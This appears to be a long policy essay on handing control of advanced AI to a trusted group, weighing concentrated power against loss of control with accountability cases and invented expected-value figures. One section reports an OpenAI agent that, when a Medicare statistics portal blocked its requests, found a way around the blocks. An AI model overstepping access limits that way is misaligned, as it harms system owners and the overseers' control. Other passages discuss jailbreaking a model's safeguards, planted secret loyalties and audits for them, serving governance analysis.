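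Other definitions produce very different figures. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* puts the chance that the present course leads to stable autocracy above 50 per cent. The paper is mainly about AI displacing workers faster than public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure can respond, and its author expects to be wrong in specific ways. Both estimates can be right, because an autocracy run by a party of several thousand people would exceed the limit of 25, though most people outside the party would still regard it as a disaster.

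### What centralising would change

The 23 per cent is a forecast of what will happen, so it does not show whether a handover would make things better or worse. That depends on which routes a handover would open or close.

Merging the companies into a national project would make it harder for a company leader to act alone, because no independent company could grow powerful out of sight and officials would be inside the organisation. However, the same executive might become the project's director, with access to the government's data and the rivals' computers. If the government supervised the director well, the danger would shift to the head of government, who already poses most of it, according to nonplus.

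A national project would also make it easier for a president and a company to form an alliance. With several companies, a president who wanted illegitimate help would have to find an executive willing to give it, and a competitor might notice or refuse to cooperate. In a national project, the president would have authority over the only people who could provide that help. Hadshar and Davidson think a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, largely because of this kind of danger.

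Handing control to the leading company would create no new link to the president, but it would remove the competitors that might expose the company and leave the government as the main check. A short pause followed by a fast handover is especially risky because officials might have only weeks to learn what the company's AI could do.

Centralising AI development could make an autocracy less likely to overtake the democracies, if the merged project is faster or more secure than the separate companies and does not provoke a rival to merge its own developers. An autocracy would have little domestic power-sharing to lose, so it might find merging easier.

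A project with a longer lead would also be more likely to become a world government by accident. A shared limit on every developer would make this less likely, because no project could get far enough ahead while the limit held.

These comparisons matter less if a race ends in a monopoly anyway. AI Futures predicted in *AI 2027* that the companies' race would end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Forethought expects that if a private company reached AGI first, its government would intervene and hastily set up a government project without allies. *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* also says that the government would more likely than not expropriate the company on a pretext of national security.

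If that is right, a planned handover gives up little and offers a chance to choose who holds power. Suppose a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in a monopoly. A handover then gives up a 20 per cent chance that power stays spread out, which may be worth it for a much better monopolist. If the race has only a 30 per cent chance of ending in a monopoly, a handover gives up a 70 per cent chance that power stays spread out. Hadshar and Davidson do not think a monopoly is inevitable, and the size of an intelligence explosion is too uncertain to rule out either figure.

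Competition between several developers would not solve the whole problem, however. Labour now receives about 55 per cent of GDP, and automation would shift some of that to the owners of machines, who are far fewer than workers. A state that could fund itself from its data centres might resemble today's oil states, which need little tax from their citizens and usually have a poor political record. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* argues that this could happen even if no developer had a decisive lead.

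Ball wants enough strong parties that no small set of them can dominate the rest. He does not think power should be as dispersed as possible, because a world in which any individual could easily harm millions of people would also be badly balanced. His aim is reasonable, although his employer would be one of the strong parties.

### Whether partners would stop it

A trusted group could consist of several governments, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. This is the main reason Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a national project. Surveys offer some support for choosing those countries. Across 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strongman or the army, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join.

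A coalition's protection against dictatorship depends on how likely each leader is to want one. MacAskill assumed that each of nine leaders had a one-in-ten chance of wanting a dictatorship, and calculated that five of them would almost never all want it. If the chance is three in ten, the probability that at least five do rises from less than one in a thousand to about one in ten. Leaders also influence one another, and voters in different countries respond to the same crises, so the leaders' chances of wanting a dictatorship are not independent. Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) reports that almost 40 per cent of the world's people live in countries that are becoming more autocratic, against about 5 per cent in countries that are becoming more democratic. A coalition that starts with only sound democracies might contain several unsound ones ten years later.

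Bringing in allies also removes an outside check on the project. The Netherlands or Japan can restrain a purely American project by withholding chipmaking equipment. Once every important supplier has joined, the project has more military power, fewer enemies and no foreign supplier that could cut it off. A coalition is therefore more likely than a single country to become a world government, but less likely to become a dictatorship. That is a good trade-off for anyone who thinks some project will end up in charge regardless, but much harder to accept for anyone who thinks power could stay spread out.

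### Whether the group would give power back

Members of a trusted group would probably want others to see them as legitimate. They might have taken the job because they feared a dictatorship, and most people prefer admiration to hatred. Forethought suggests that some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. As long as nobody knows who will win, even the most powerful leaders have reason to support safeguards, since any of them could lose.

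That reason weakens as soon as the handover happens, because the group then knows it has won and has the opportunity that the safeguards should have prevented. Past rulers also sought legitimacy because they needed soldiers and taxpayers to cooperate. Without that need, the group's only remaining reason to seek legitimacy is its members' own wish for approval. The committee in *AI 2027* refrains from taking over, but only its members' good character protects everyone else.

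A sincere group could also find reasons to keep control. If it took control to end a race, giving the technology back to competing states might restart it. If it took control to protect democracy, it might hesitate to give superintelligence to a newly elected president it distrusted. Even if each delay were sensible, together they could make an emergency arrangement permanent.

A fixed date for renegotiation, as in MacAskill's plan, might prevent this. Forethought expects people to design better institutions once they have had more time to think and advanced AI to help them, which is a reason not to make the first arrangement permanent. *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* gives another reason, arguing that locking in liberal democracy would protect people from totalitarianism but also prevent them from ever adopting something better. An expiry date avoids this lock-in only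 if someone can still enforce it when it arrives.

### If the alternative is an autocracy

The best reason to accept these dangers is that an autocracy might otherwise win the race. An autocrat who controlled superintelligence would not have to overcome a free press or independent courts. In GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?*, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, warns that the technology could strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. He also thinks China may be overconfident about its ability to control it.

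Forethought roughly compares the outcomes by counting how many people have a say. Going from one person in charge to 100 million people with a say multiplies that number by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only about tenfold. By this measure, a democratic coalition that leaves out most of humanity is still far better than a dictator. The comparison ignores the quality of people's influence, and it holds only while the coalition stays democratic. If two dozen people took control of the coalition, nearly all of the advantage would disappear.

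The threat from an autocracy can justify building AI quickly and protecting it well, but it does not by itself justify putting one group in charge. Buchanan wants the United States to stay ahead while preventing companies and the state from gaining too much power. Supporters of a handover have to show that separate, well-protected developers would be substantially more likely to lose than a single group. Kokotajlo estimates the American lead at about six months, so they may be able to show this if an intelligence explosion is near. If progress is slow, a rival has more time to catch up, but briefly falling behind also matters less.

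### Facts that would move the estimates

The most important unknown is how much AI progress would speed up once AI did nearly all the research. If new bottlenecks limited the speedup to a factor of two or three, competitors could stay close, and it would be much less likely that a world government formed by accident or that a company escaped state control. Both would be more likely if the speedup were much larger and needed no new factories or foreign parts.

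Experiments could test how well auditors detect secret loyalties in AI models. One team would plant the loyalties in models of different sizes, and independent auditors would look for them without knowing which models had them. If the auditors found nearly all of them, even in models more capable than their own tools, company leaders would pose less danger than they seem to. A low success rate would be most worrying for a single project, because fewer outsiders would be checking its models.

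Military contracts would provide evidence of whether armies are buying AI that is loyal to the head of government. The danger of a head of government using AI to take or keep power would fall if armies bought systems from several suppliers and required those systems to refuse illegal orders from anyone, including the commander-in-chief. It would rise if a government replaced large numbers of soldiers or officials with AI that put the leader's instructions first.

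The 8 per cent figure for company leaders should rise if officials regularly learn about new AI abilities months after a company has begun using them. It should fall if officials have full access, but the chance of a president misusing that access may then rise. The rest of the estimate depends heavily on China. Evidence that China was far behind, or that its developers could not keep up without American models, would weaken the case for accepting a powerful group at home to avoid a worse one abroad.

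## Can a trusted group be chosen well and held to account?

The risk that a trusted group will abuse its power depends partly on who picks its members and who can correct them afterwards. A power holder is accountable if outsiders can see what it does, demand reasons, and correct or remove it. Nobody has yet handed control of advanced AI to such a group, but several times in 2026 companies and governments had to decide whom to trust with frontier AI. Most of these decisions were about who could use a model, which matters less than who controls it, yet some of the disputes still lasted for months.

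### Picking the trusted users

In April, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because the model was so good at hacking. Its Project Glasswing programme gave selected organisations early access so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers did. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software.

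Anthropic made this choice alone. Deciding quickly and in private helped because defenders needed a head start, but Anthropic announced no way for an organisation left off the list to appeal. The White House could object informally, and an official said the administration opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. One reported reason was that Anthropic lacked the computing power, which the company denied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

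On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Officials had asked it to hold off, but it went ahead, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

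Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that Lutnick's letter did not specify the danger and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The evidence was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including a competitor's, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was not neutral, but without a written case from the government, outsiders had little other information to judge by.

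On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to what his letter called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The controls ended on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the Amazon technique. It also promised to let the government test future frontier models before release.

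In less than three months, the power to decide who was trusted had passed from a company to a cabinet secretary. Congress had not debated the change, and an executive order issued ten days before the ban had deliberately avoided a licensing system. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, told his followers that he couldn't tell whether the ban was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The procedure's main fault is that officials can act without giving reasons, which leaves the public unable to distinguish a sincere safety decision from a political punishment.

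More encouragingly, the government acted three days after the release and reversed itself 18 days later, when Anthropic had something to offer. A trusted group with nobody above it could make a similar mistake and face no pressure to correct it.

### A supplier's limits and a government's power

Ball had reason to suspect punishment, because Anthropic and the government were already in court. The Pentagon wanted to use AI "for any lawful purpose", but Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. When Anthropic refused to drop these limits in February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which kept its products out of defence work. OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first move against Anthropic,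 according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

Anthropic challenged both designations and got opposite rulings. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

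The appeal depended partly on the definition of a supply-chain risk. The law covers the risk that somebody will sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that these words describe hostile acts, and that it had been open about its limits. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority held that the law requires no malice. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, these had stopped it from doing things government users asked for, and the Pentagon could not be sure that it would work as needed in a military operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a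 reprint of an ABC News story.

Both rulings can stand because the courts applied different laws. But the judges also disagreed about motive. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the majority saw a failed contract negotiation. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

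This was much better accountability than Anthropic's customers got in June. Both sides had to argue in public, the judges published their reasons, and the loser could ask for a rehearing. It was also slow and expensive. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*).

The dispute makes it hard to see either the government or the company as the obvious group to trust. An elected government can fairly claim that a private company should not set the limits of its military policy. But a company has good reason to refuse to help with mass surveillance, and its refusal is a weak check if another supplier will sign within hours. If there were a single national project, the Pentagon would have no other supplier. The project's staff could then bargain much harder, but the government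 would also have a much stronger reason to replace them.

Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer suggested the main issue was trust. In the California case, Justice Department lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the military cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. If the Pentagon cannot check a model it is buying, ordinary citizens are unlikely to be able to check one that a trusted group keeps to itself.

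### Twelve weeks before Australia knew

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was looking up public spending on medicine as part of an internal test, and when the portal blocked some of its requests, it found a way around the blocks. The Australian government did not hear about the break-in until 10 September.

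According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach, on 11 August, and another 30 to report it. It emailed a public mailbox that security researchers use to report vulnerabilities, and the agency that received the email took five more days to alert Australia's signals directorate. OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

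OpenAI alone decided when and how to tell Australia about the intrusion, and nobody could object to the delay because they didn't know about it. Once Prime Minister Anthony Albanese knew, he complained to Sam Altman and set up a task force to examine whether anyone had committed a crime and whether the law needed to change. He also wanted to know why the government's systems had failed to detect the intrusion, as Jose and Thomas reported in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (2026).

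The damage seems to have been small. The portal holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But the reporting delay was nearly as long as the three-month pause that Kokotajlo considers too short for alignment. A group that reported its failures this slowly could have a serious accident and complete a handover before any foreign government found out.

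### How secrecy misleads the group itself

Kokotajlo argues that secrecy also leads a small group to misjudge its own AI. Tests for misalignment rarely produce clear results, so somebody has to interpret them. In a secret project, only a few insiders do this, and they built the system, want it to succeed and hear mostly from one another. If they settle on a reassuring explanation, the scientists most likely to challenge it never see the data. The project could appoint internal critics, but its leaders would choose them and could ignore them without anyone outside finding out.

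METR's experience lends this some support. Cotra, who works there, describes on the blog Planned Obsolescence how METR assessed the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The evaluators had to show in advance how each question related to misalignment. They could ask whether a model reasoned in neuralese, but they couldn't ask for a detailed description of how the company trained it. The companies could redact what they had shared, so for months only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence. When they could talk to more of their peers, many new considerations came up. During another exercise, one evaluator spent three weeks hiding from his manager how the work was going.

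Cotra would prefer the "total research transparency" that Plan A proposes. Everyone could see almost anything that a company's researchers could see, though model weights and customer data would stay protected. Outsiders could run the same experiments and discover dangers they hadn't known to ask about. Rules would also be easier to enforce, because researchers at competing companies would have the expertise and the motive to point out violations as they happened. Training a secret loyalty into a model would be much harder with so many people watching.

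One objection to openness is that it also helps rivals and thieves. Cotra accepts that total transparency would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and a large part of the American lead over China. Protecting the weights only partly solves this, since a rival with enough chips could use the published methods to train a similar model. The objection is close to decisive for a company that is using up its lead to pause, because publishing everything would end the pause early. Openness does much less harm after an agreement has bound the rivals and inspectors have found most of their chips.

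However, some secrets are more useful to a rival than others. A training method could save a competitor months of work, while prompt notice of the Medicare breach would have been almost no help. A group could keep its methods secret and still publish the rules its AI follows, the names of the people who may change those rules, and reports of its accidents. It could show the rest to evaluators. Cotra expects the world to settle for some system of outside auditing, and is most hopeful about evaluators who work inside the companies.

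### Letting property law do the checking

A trusted group would need new rules about what to publish and whom to admit, whereas *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes relying on older ones. In this model, one or more ordinary companies develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments around the world buy their shares. The host government regulates the companies but promises not to nationalise them. The government could still forbid a dangerous product, while the company would keep its own managers and legal rights, so each would have a kind of veto over the other. Chinese investors could also buy shares, which might make Beijing slightly less eager to race or to sabotage the leader.

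Bostrom thinks that opening ownership to investors worldwide would distribute influence more widely than a national project would. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has an equal share and 1 if one person has everything. By his estimate, the coefficient for world share ownership is roughly 0.90 to 0.92. For a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else, it would be 0.96, because 95.8 per cent of humanity would be excluded. Both figures indicate extreme inequality, and the difference between them is small.

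Owning most of the shares also doesn't guarantee control. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If the founders held 1 per cent of all shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have about 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely spread, but such a structure would make it easy for founders to keep control.

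The main attraction of his model is that it could start immediately, since the present industry already resembles it. Property law also has centuries of practice behind it, unlike a new treaty body. Public companies must disclose more than private ones and follow rules that protect whistleblowers, which is one reason some AI companies had preferred to stay private.

But in June 2026 the government shut off Anthropic's best models overnight without seizing the company, which suggests that respect for property may not protect a company's independence. Bostrom hopes that investors will defend an AI company against political pressure, but they might instead press it to give in. Bove suggests that Anthropic had reason to appease the White House because open hostility could hinder its share listing. And if investors did make nationalisation nearly impossible, they would also remove one way to stop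 a company that was abusing its power.

Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one AGI company or several. A single company would be a trusted group with shareholders, who would find it as hard as everyone else to learn what its managers were doing. He admits that regulation cannot keep up with very rapid progress. Executives would then have to use their own judgment, as commanders do in battle, and the outcome would depend on their values and competence. He suggests regular meetings with a government task force, or government representatives inside the company.

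### Vetoes, whistleblowers and AI that refuses

A veto divided among several countries can work faster than a lawsuit. In one design that Bostrom describes, each country holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends signed messages to the data centres, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. If nine countries hold keys and the computers need four messages, six countries would have to stay silent to stop them, so a single hostile government could not. MacAskill's plan also gives the founders kill switches, along with votes on major decisions. These switches are useful only if the host country can't rewire the computers and the key holders learn when something is wrong.

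A whistleblower might expose a plot within the group. In the earlier example, ten plotters who each had a 2 per cent chance of revealing the plot had only about an 18 per cent chance of exposure. If legal protection and a safe way to report raised each person's chance to 10 per cent, the chance of exposure would rise to 65 per cent. With only three plotters at that rate, it would be 27 per cent. Protecting whistleblowers is cheap and worthwhile, but it helps less as AI replaces the people who might speak up.

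AI systems could make up for some of that loss if developers trained them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. If a plotter replaced soldiers and officials with such systems, the systems might still refuse to help. Developers already train for related values. For example, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the D.C. Circuit that Claude's training includes respect for political freedom.

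Such training works better against a president or a general than against the developer, who can train a new version without the refusals. Users can also trick a model out of refusing, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to this. The stricter filter that ended the June dispute blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests.

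An army would mind mistaken refusals more than a programmer does. A model that refused only illegal orders would be consistent with the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful purpose", but a model that has to judge whether an order is legal will sometimes refuse a lawful one. On the appeals court majority's reading, the Pentagon might then be able to exclude the supplier as a security risk. Companies that sell to the military therefore have a reason to weaken the refusals that would matter most in a coup. Congress could fix this by requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders and protecting suppliers who comply.

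### What a fast handover leaves in place

Many of these checks take longer than a fast handover would allow.

| Decision or disclosure in 2026 | Time it took |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's new models | 3 days after release |
| Commerce Department lifts the restrictions | 18 days |
| METR assesses AI research at Anthropic | 11 weeks |
| OpenAI tells Australia about the breach | 12 weeks |
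| California court rules on one Pentagon designation | Nearly 6 months |
| Appeals court rules on the other | More than 6 months |

If control changed hands two months after a pause began, only the Commerce Department's decisions would have come in time, and officials explained the first of those least. Shareholder votes, new regulations and international negotiations would mostly come too late. Courts can act sooner by issuing temporary orders, as Lin did before her final ruling, but an order restrains only people who obey it or can be forced to.

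Checks are most likely to survive if people set them up in advance. Evaluators who already work inside a company can notice a change of plan in days, while a new team would still be negotiating access. Foreign governments that already hold keys can stop a data centre without first winning a lawsuit. An AI's refusals work as fast as the AI does, provided outsiders have tested the model and several parties must approve any retraining. A whistleblower can send a warning in minutes, but the warning achieves little unless the person who receives it can stop something.

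Even these checks may not last. A group with far more capable AI than anyone else could look for ways around the keys, mislead its evaluators or train a replacement model in secret. The checks would be most useful in the first weeks, while the group still depended on data centres and staff that others could withhold.

A company can invite evaluators, protect whistleblowers and publish its rules without anyone else's agreement, so it has little excuse for waiting until a handover is near. But it can't give foreign governments keys to switch off American data centres unless the US government agrees. If the US government refused and control passed quickly to an American group, other countries could only protest diplomatically and withhold whatever supplies they still controlled.

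## How to weigh loss of control against concentrated power

Checks on a trusted group might not last long after a handover. People who support a handover therefore have to accept some chance of lasting rule by a few in exchange for a lower chance of losing control of AI. A simple calculation can't settle whether that tradeoff is worthwhile, but it shows which disagreements matter most.

### A calculation with invented numbers

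Suppose the development of superintelligence can end in three ways. If humans lose control, the outcome is worth 0. If they keep control and power stays spread out, it is worth 1. If they keep control but a few people entrench themselves in power, it is worth v, which most people would put somewhere in between. Let L be the chance of losing control, and C the chance of entrenched rule by a few if humans keep control. The expected value of a policy is then:

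(1 − L)(1 − C(1 − v))

The first bracket is the chance that humans keep control. The second is how good the result is on average if they do. The table applies the formula to a race and a handover, and all its figures are invented.

| | Race | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing control (L) | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of narrow rule if humans keep control (C) | 20% | 45% |
| Overall chance of narrow rule | 14% | 36% |
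| Overall chance of the good outcome | 56% | 44% |
| Expected value if v = 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Expected value if v = 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The handover makes narrow rule 22 percentage points more likely, loss of control 10 points less likely, and the good outcome 12 points less likely. It is therefore the better policy only if 22v is greater than 12, which means v must be above about 0.55.

On these figures, then, many people who believe that rule by a few is better than losing control (v above 0) should still prefer the race.

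The result is also very sensitive to L. If the handover reduced the chance of losing control to 10 per cent instead of 20, the break-even value of v would fall to about 0.25. If it reduced the chance only to 25 per cent, the break-even value would rise to about 0.75. Nobody can estimate L to within five percentage points, so two people with the same view of dictatorship can reasonably reach opposite conclusions.

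The overall level of danger matters too. Suppose the chance of losing control is 55 per cent in a race and 45 per cent after a handover, still a ten-point reduction. The break-even value drops to about 0.37, because there are fewer good outcomes for narrow rule to spoil. This is one reason people who are very worried about alignment tend to be more willing to accept concentrated power.

### How bad lasting rule by a few would be

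The value v is an average over very different possible rulers, so a small chance of a very cruel one can matter more than what the typical ruler is like. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 60 per cent chance that the rulers are decent (worth 0.8), a 30 per cent chance that they are selfish (0.2) and a 10 per cent chance that they are cruel. If cruel rule is as bad as losing control (0), v is 0.54, almost exactly the break-even value. If cruel rule is much worse than that (−2), v falls to 0.34 and the race is clearly better.

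People also disagree about what makes life under such rulers good or bad. Rodriguez and Cox report that in the *AI 2040* scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, but a citizens' dividend makes everyone feel very rich. A small ruling group with a similar economy could afford to be just as generous. Someone who cares mostly about health and comfort might then set v at 0.8 or higher, while someone who cares mostly about self-government might set it near 0.2 for the same regime.

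Rule by the trusted group may not be worth the same as rule by the winner of a race. The winner gets power by being fast, whereas a planned handover at least lets people choose the group. If rule by the winner is worth 0.3, rule by the trusted group needs to be worth only about 0.45 for the handover to be better. But people who want power have the most reason to seek a place in the group, so choosing it deliberately could also produce worse rulers than a race would.

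Past dictatorships were rarely permanent, partly because dictators die, but superintelligence may change that. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that it could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A dictator would presumably be among the first to benefit. Kokotajlo also contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which a president could hardly use to win a political struggle at home.

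The handover looks better if narrow rule can end. If, under both policies, a third of the regimes would collapse or give up power early enough to count as good outcomes, C falls to about 13 per cent for the race and 30 per cent for the handover, and the break-even value of v falls from 0.55 to 0.32. This adjustment belongs in C because C covers only entrenched rule. Also raising v because the rulers might step down would count the same possibility twice.

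### War, linked risks and the chance to change course

The formula leaves out war. If a handover added a 5 per cent chance of a war as bad as losing control, its expected value at v = 0.7 would fall from 0.69 to just under 0.66, erasing its advantage over the race. A war that most people survived would reduce the value less, and a race might also start a war. Still, anyone who favours a handover by a small margin needs to be fairly sure that rivals would not fight to prevent it.

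L and C may also have a common cause. A very fast intelligence explosion, for instance, would make it harder to keep control and easier for one group to get far ahead. Suppose a fast and a slow explosion are equally likely. In the fast case L is 50 per cent and C is 70 per cent, and in the slow case both are 10 per cent. The formula should then use about 31 per cent for C, because humans keep control more often in the slow case and that case should count for more. Using the simple average of 40 per cent would overstate the danger of concentrated power.

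Policies meant to prevent loss of control can also concentrate power. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, worries most about international limits that centralise AI development and limits that give up ground to authoritarian states. He distinguishes "red-lighting", which only halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. A body that approves new systems has to examine them, so its member states might have to share algorithms and other secrets. He thinks such a body would be harder to agree on and more likely to centralise development. But a body that can only halt progress has no way to end the halt safely.

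Two policies with the same expected value can also differ in how easily people can change course later. A government that has slowed its companies can let them speed up again, but one that has given a group a decisive advantage may be unable to take it back. This favours policies that leave the choice open, especially if people are likely to learn a lot about alignment in the next few years. Carlsmith particularly wants societies to have the ability to stop, even if they don't yet know whether they will need it.

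Slowing down is not fully reversible either. Larsen (2026), who helped write the *Plan A* scenario, reports Tom Davidson's criticism that the plan builds up "dry tinder", because countries would have far more computing power than before and could quickly turn it to AI research if the deal collapsed. Larsen's best guess is that a tenth of the computing power makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio holds in the other direction, a tenfold increase during the slowdown would shorten an 18-month explosion to three months.

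Plan A calls for destroying the new data centres if the deal breaks down. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that delaying this by only days could be fatal. A country that planned to break the deal might first disable the shutdown mechanisms in its chips, then fly in troops to protect the buildings. One possible remedy is to bar each country from keeping any armed forces near its data centres, or near the country that hosts them. That would make the deal safer, but it would require much more of both armies.

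### What waiting costs people alive today

The formula also leaves out the harm caused by delay, which Bostrom's paper is largely about. Kokotajlo compares even Plan A to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Bostrom rejects that comparison because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe, while about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether and when to have a risky operation.

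He adopts a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes they have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it is launched and doesn't immediately kill everyone. If x is the chance that it does, and the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching gives them a longer life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40. This is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

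That number depends on superintelligence ending ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent. The number is also of little use for judging handovers. If C is 45 per cent and life under narrow rule is worth only 0.3 as much, the limit drops only to about 96 per cent, because 1,400 years of even a much worse life outweigh 40 ordinary years. On this view, concentrated power is therefore a weak reason never to build superintelligence, though it can still be a good reason to choose one way of building it over another.

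People can also wait and launch later, when safety research has made more progress. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a constant proportion each year, but people keep dying in the meantime. It is worth waiting as long as the fall in risk saves more expected years of life than the delay costs. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r the rate at which risk falls, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). For a starting risk of 30 per cent, the same as L in the invented race, that rule gives these results:

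| Fall in risk per year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 30% |
| 10% | 4.5 years | 19% |
| 20% | 5.0 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.1 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.5 years | 1% |

The best delay is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace. Very slow research reduces risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during the wait, while very fast research is soon finished. The best delay also depends on the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life and risk fell by 20 per cent a year, the best delay would be almost ten years instead of five.

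Bostrom adds that people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, because the extra centuries of life count for less, while people who expect a much better life after superintelligence should be less willing to wait. He also argues that a policy that gives priority to the old, the sick and the poor would launch superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

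The most important refinement concerns when to pause. Before anyone has a system capable of becoming superintelligent, researchers have to study weaker ones. Bostrom expects that once they have the real system, safety work will advance very rapidly for weeks or months, then fairly fast for about a year, and then with diminishing returns. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best policy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then waiting some months or a few years before fully deploying it.

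He also models a developer who doesn't know how dangerous its system is but can test it repeatedly. The developer then does best by launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing, instead of setting a fixed date. This works only if whoever decides is willing to let bad results delay the launch.

This seems to support a short pause before a handover, but companies might not wait long enough. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) describes an informal poll Kokotajlo took at a talk to about a hundred people, roughly 40 per cent of them from frontier AI companies. The typical answer was that the first company to automate its research would be about three months ahead and would give up only a third of that lead for safety. A one-month pause would cover part of the initial burst that Bostrom expects and none of the productive year after it.

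Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work may move to less careful developers or less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could push AI into military projects, where fewer people could see what was happening and a coup would be easier. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, progress could be explosive when the pause ended. A government might also build a powerful system of control to enforce the pause, or never lift the pause.

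Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to spend its lead on a pause, partly because the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. After a handover, it would no longer end this way if the trusted group stopped its competitors first. Bostrom notes in passing that a single dominant actor could keep postponing the launch forever, for instance because the people in charge are always too young and healthy to be in a hurry. A group without rivals could therefore launch too late as well as too early.

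### If future generations count

Bostrom leaves for later work a full analysis of what he calls the impersonal view, which takes into account everyone who might live in the future. But he points to his 2003 argument that, on this view, even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely. Extinction would prevent every future life, whereas a delay of a few decades would take up only a tiny part of a future that might last millions of years.

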